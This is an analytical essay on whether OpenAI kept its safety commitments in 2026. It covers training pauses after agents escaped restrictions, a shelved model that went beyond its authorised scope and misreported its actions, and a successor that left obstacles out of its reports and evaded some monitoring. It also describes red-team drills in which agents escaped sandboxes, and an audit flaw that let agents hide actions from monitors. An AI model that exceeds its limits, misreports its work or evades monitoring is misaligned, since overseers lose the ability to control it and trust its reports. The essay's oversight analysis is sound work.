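OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026, each time after its agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

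OpenAI gave both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. But it later said the two-week pause followed the attack, which didn't involve Astra. The promise to halt at the Critical level therefore can't explain the whole pause.

OpenAI says the pause kept its promise to respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it found that proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk. It is hard to give much credit for this because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which responses are appropriate, so it could hardly break the promise. A scorer would also need to find a version of the promise that OpenAI had published before the attack. The pause is better described as a response to an incident.

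The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nothing in the published framework appears to have required such a broad pause, so it too was a discretionary response to an incident.

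The incident did test a smaller promise. In August, OpenAI had described a procedure for its most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That looks like a breach, unless the alert had a lower priority or staff had isolated the agent before they stopped the run. Pausing one run for a few hours costs little compared with an 11-day stoppage, so OpenAI may have accepted a large cost but broken a promise that would have cost little to keep.

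Like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, these pauses are evidence of how much cost a developer will accept, even if they don't belong in a breach record. OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring an activity added about 20% to the computing power that activity used. It gave no dollar figure for either pause.

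The net cost of the pauses was probably much lower than the gross cost, because carrying on as before after a public security failure would have alarmed customers and regulators. The pauses are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI will give up under scrutiny than of whether it would stop a profitable model because of a worrying result in a private test.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that situation, because internal tests prompted OpenAI's decision not to release the model in October as planned. OpenAI announced the decision in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests, the model did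 not accurately disclose its actions. It was not involved in the 20 September incident.

Shelving the model looks like a discretionary choice, because Jain spoke of a "trade-off" and a high bar for release, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have identified a threshold in the framework that the model failed. The framework's requirement for adequate safeguards could still have applied, since a model with advanced cyber skills that ignores limits is dangerous. Shelving it may therefore have kept that promise too, but this would be hard to establish without knowing whether OpenAI could have released the model under its own rules.

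The choice was probably costly, though less costly than abandoning a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version. The earlier version was due in October, so the delay was at most about seven weeks, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work might also have sold badly, which would lower the net cost further.

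The replacement raises doubts about how firm the bar was. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new model's omissions may have been much less serious, but no one can check unless OpenAI publishes the bar and both models' results.

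OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after that release, groups the pauses and the shelved model together as examples of the company taking more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI may well have made the decisions that way, but for a breach record, a standard that a company applies at its own discretion differs from a promise that others could have held it to.

### Can drills, forecasts or audits replace a test?

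Waiting for a real trigger is a dangerous way to learn whether a promise works, and drills are the most developed alternative. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it then fixed the weaknesses, and that it found no easy escape route that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors.

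This drill showed that the safeguards had failed, which is better evidence about containment than any written policy could give. A company can break a promise to contain a model because it isn't able to keep it, and drills are good at revealing that. But keeping a promise to pause mostly requires willingness to lose money, which a drill barely tests because everyone knows that work will soon resume. A developer could rehearse stopping a training run and measure how long it took, but a fast response would rule out only one kind of lapse.

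Independent forecasters could estimate the probability that a developer will keep an untested promise, using information that Laplace's rule leaves out, such as the developer's finances, its competitors and its leaders' past decisions. But forecasters need a track record to be trusted, and pauses are too rare to provide one. They could practise on commitments that are easier to keep, although success there wouldn't prove that they could predict harder ones. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists a different kind of forecast, which uses simulated internal coding work to predict how the model will misbehave. That may help a company decide whether a model is safe to deploy, but it doesn't predict whether the company will keep its promises.

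A readiness audit is more promising because reviewers can check facts in advance. They could ask whether the developer has written the required standard, who has authority to stop a run, and whether supply contracts would make a long pause ruinous. If a reviewer had asked in 2025 about the missing Critical standard, OpenAI would have had more than a year to write one before needing it for Astra.

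Some of this work has begun. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A scorer could record that the review took place and count the vulnerabilities as evidence about readiness, but shouldn't give credit for the fixes until someone has checked them.

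None of these substitutes should count as keeping an untested promise. It seems better to score readiness as a separate commitment with its own, much lower cost. If D passed an audit that cost $1 million, for example, its dollar-weighted range would still be about 10–100%, which is right, because the audit would not show whether D would give up $1 billion.

Developers could also make promises that come due more often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, although OpenAI calls that an aspiration. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A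 firm public promise of this kind would be kept or broken at every run or release, so a record of comparable trials would build up within a year or two.

Most of those outcomes would be easy to produce if the reviews nearly always ended in approval. Reviews that went against a valuable model would be the informative ones, so a scorer would need to know how many models failed and what the developer did next.

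OpenAI later proposed a stronger requirement for the whole industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially. Developers would then have to provide evidence before the dangerous model existed, and outsiders would notice if that evidence was missing. Developers would first have to show that humans can adequately monitor the model's behaviour. Even that could be difficult, since OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring.
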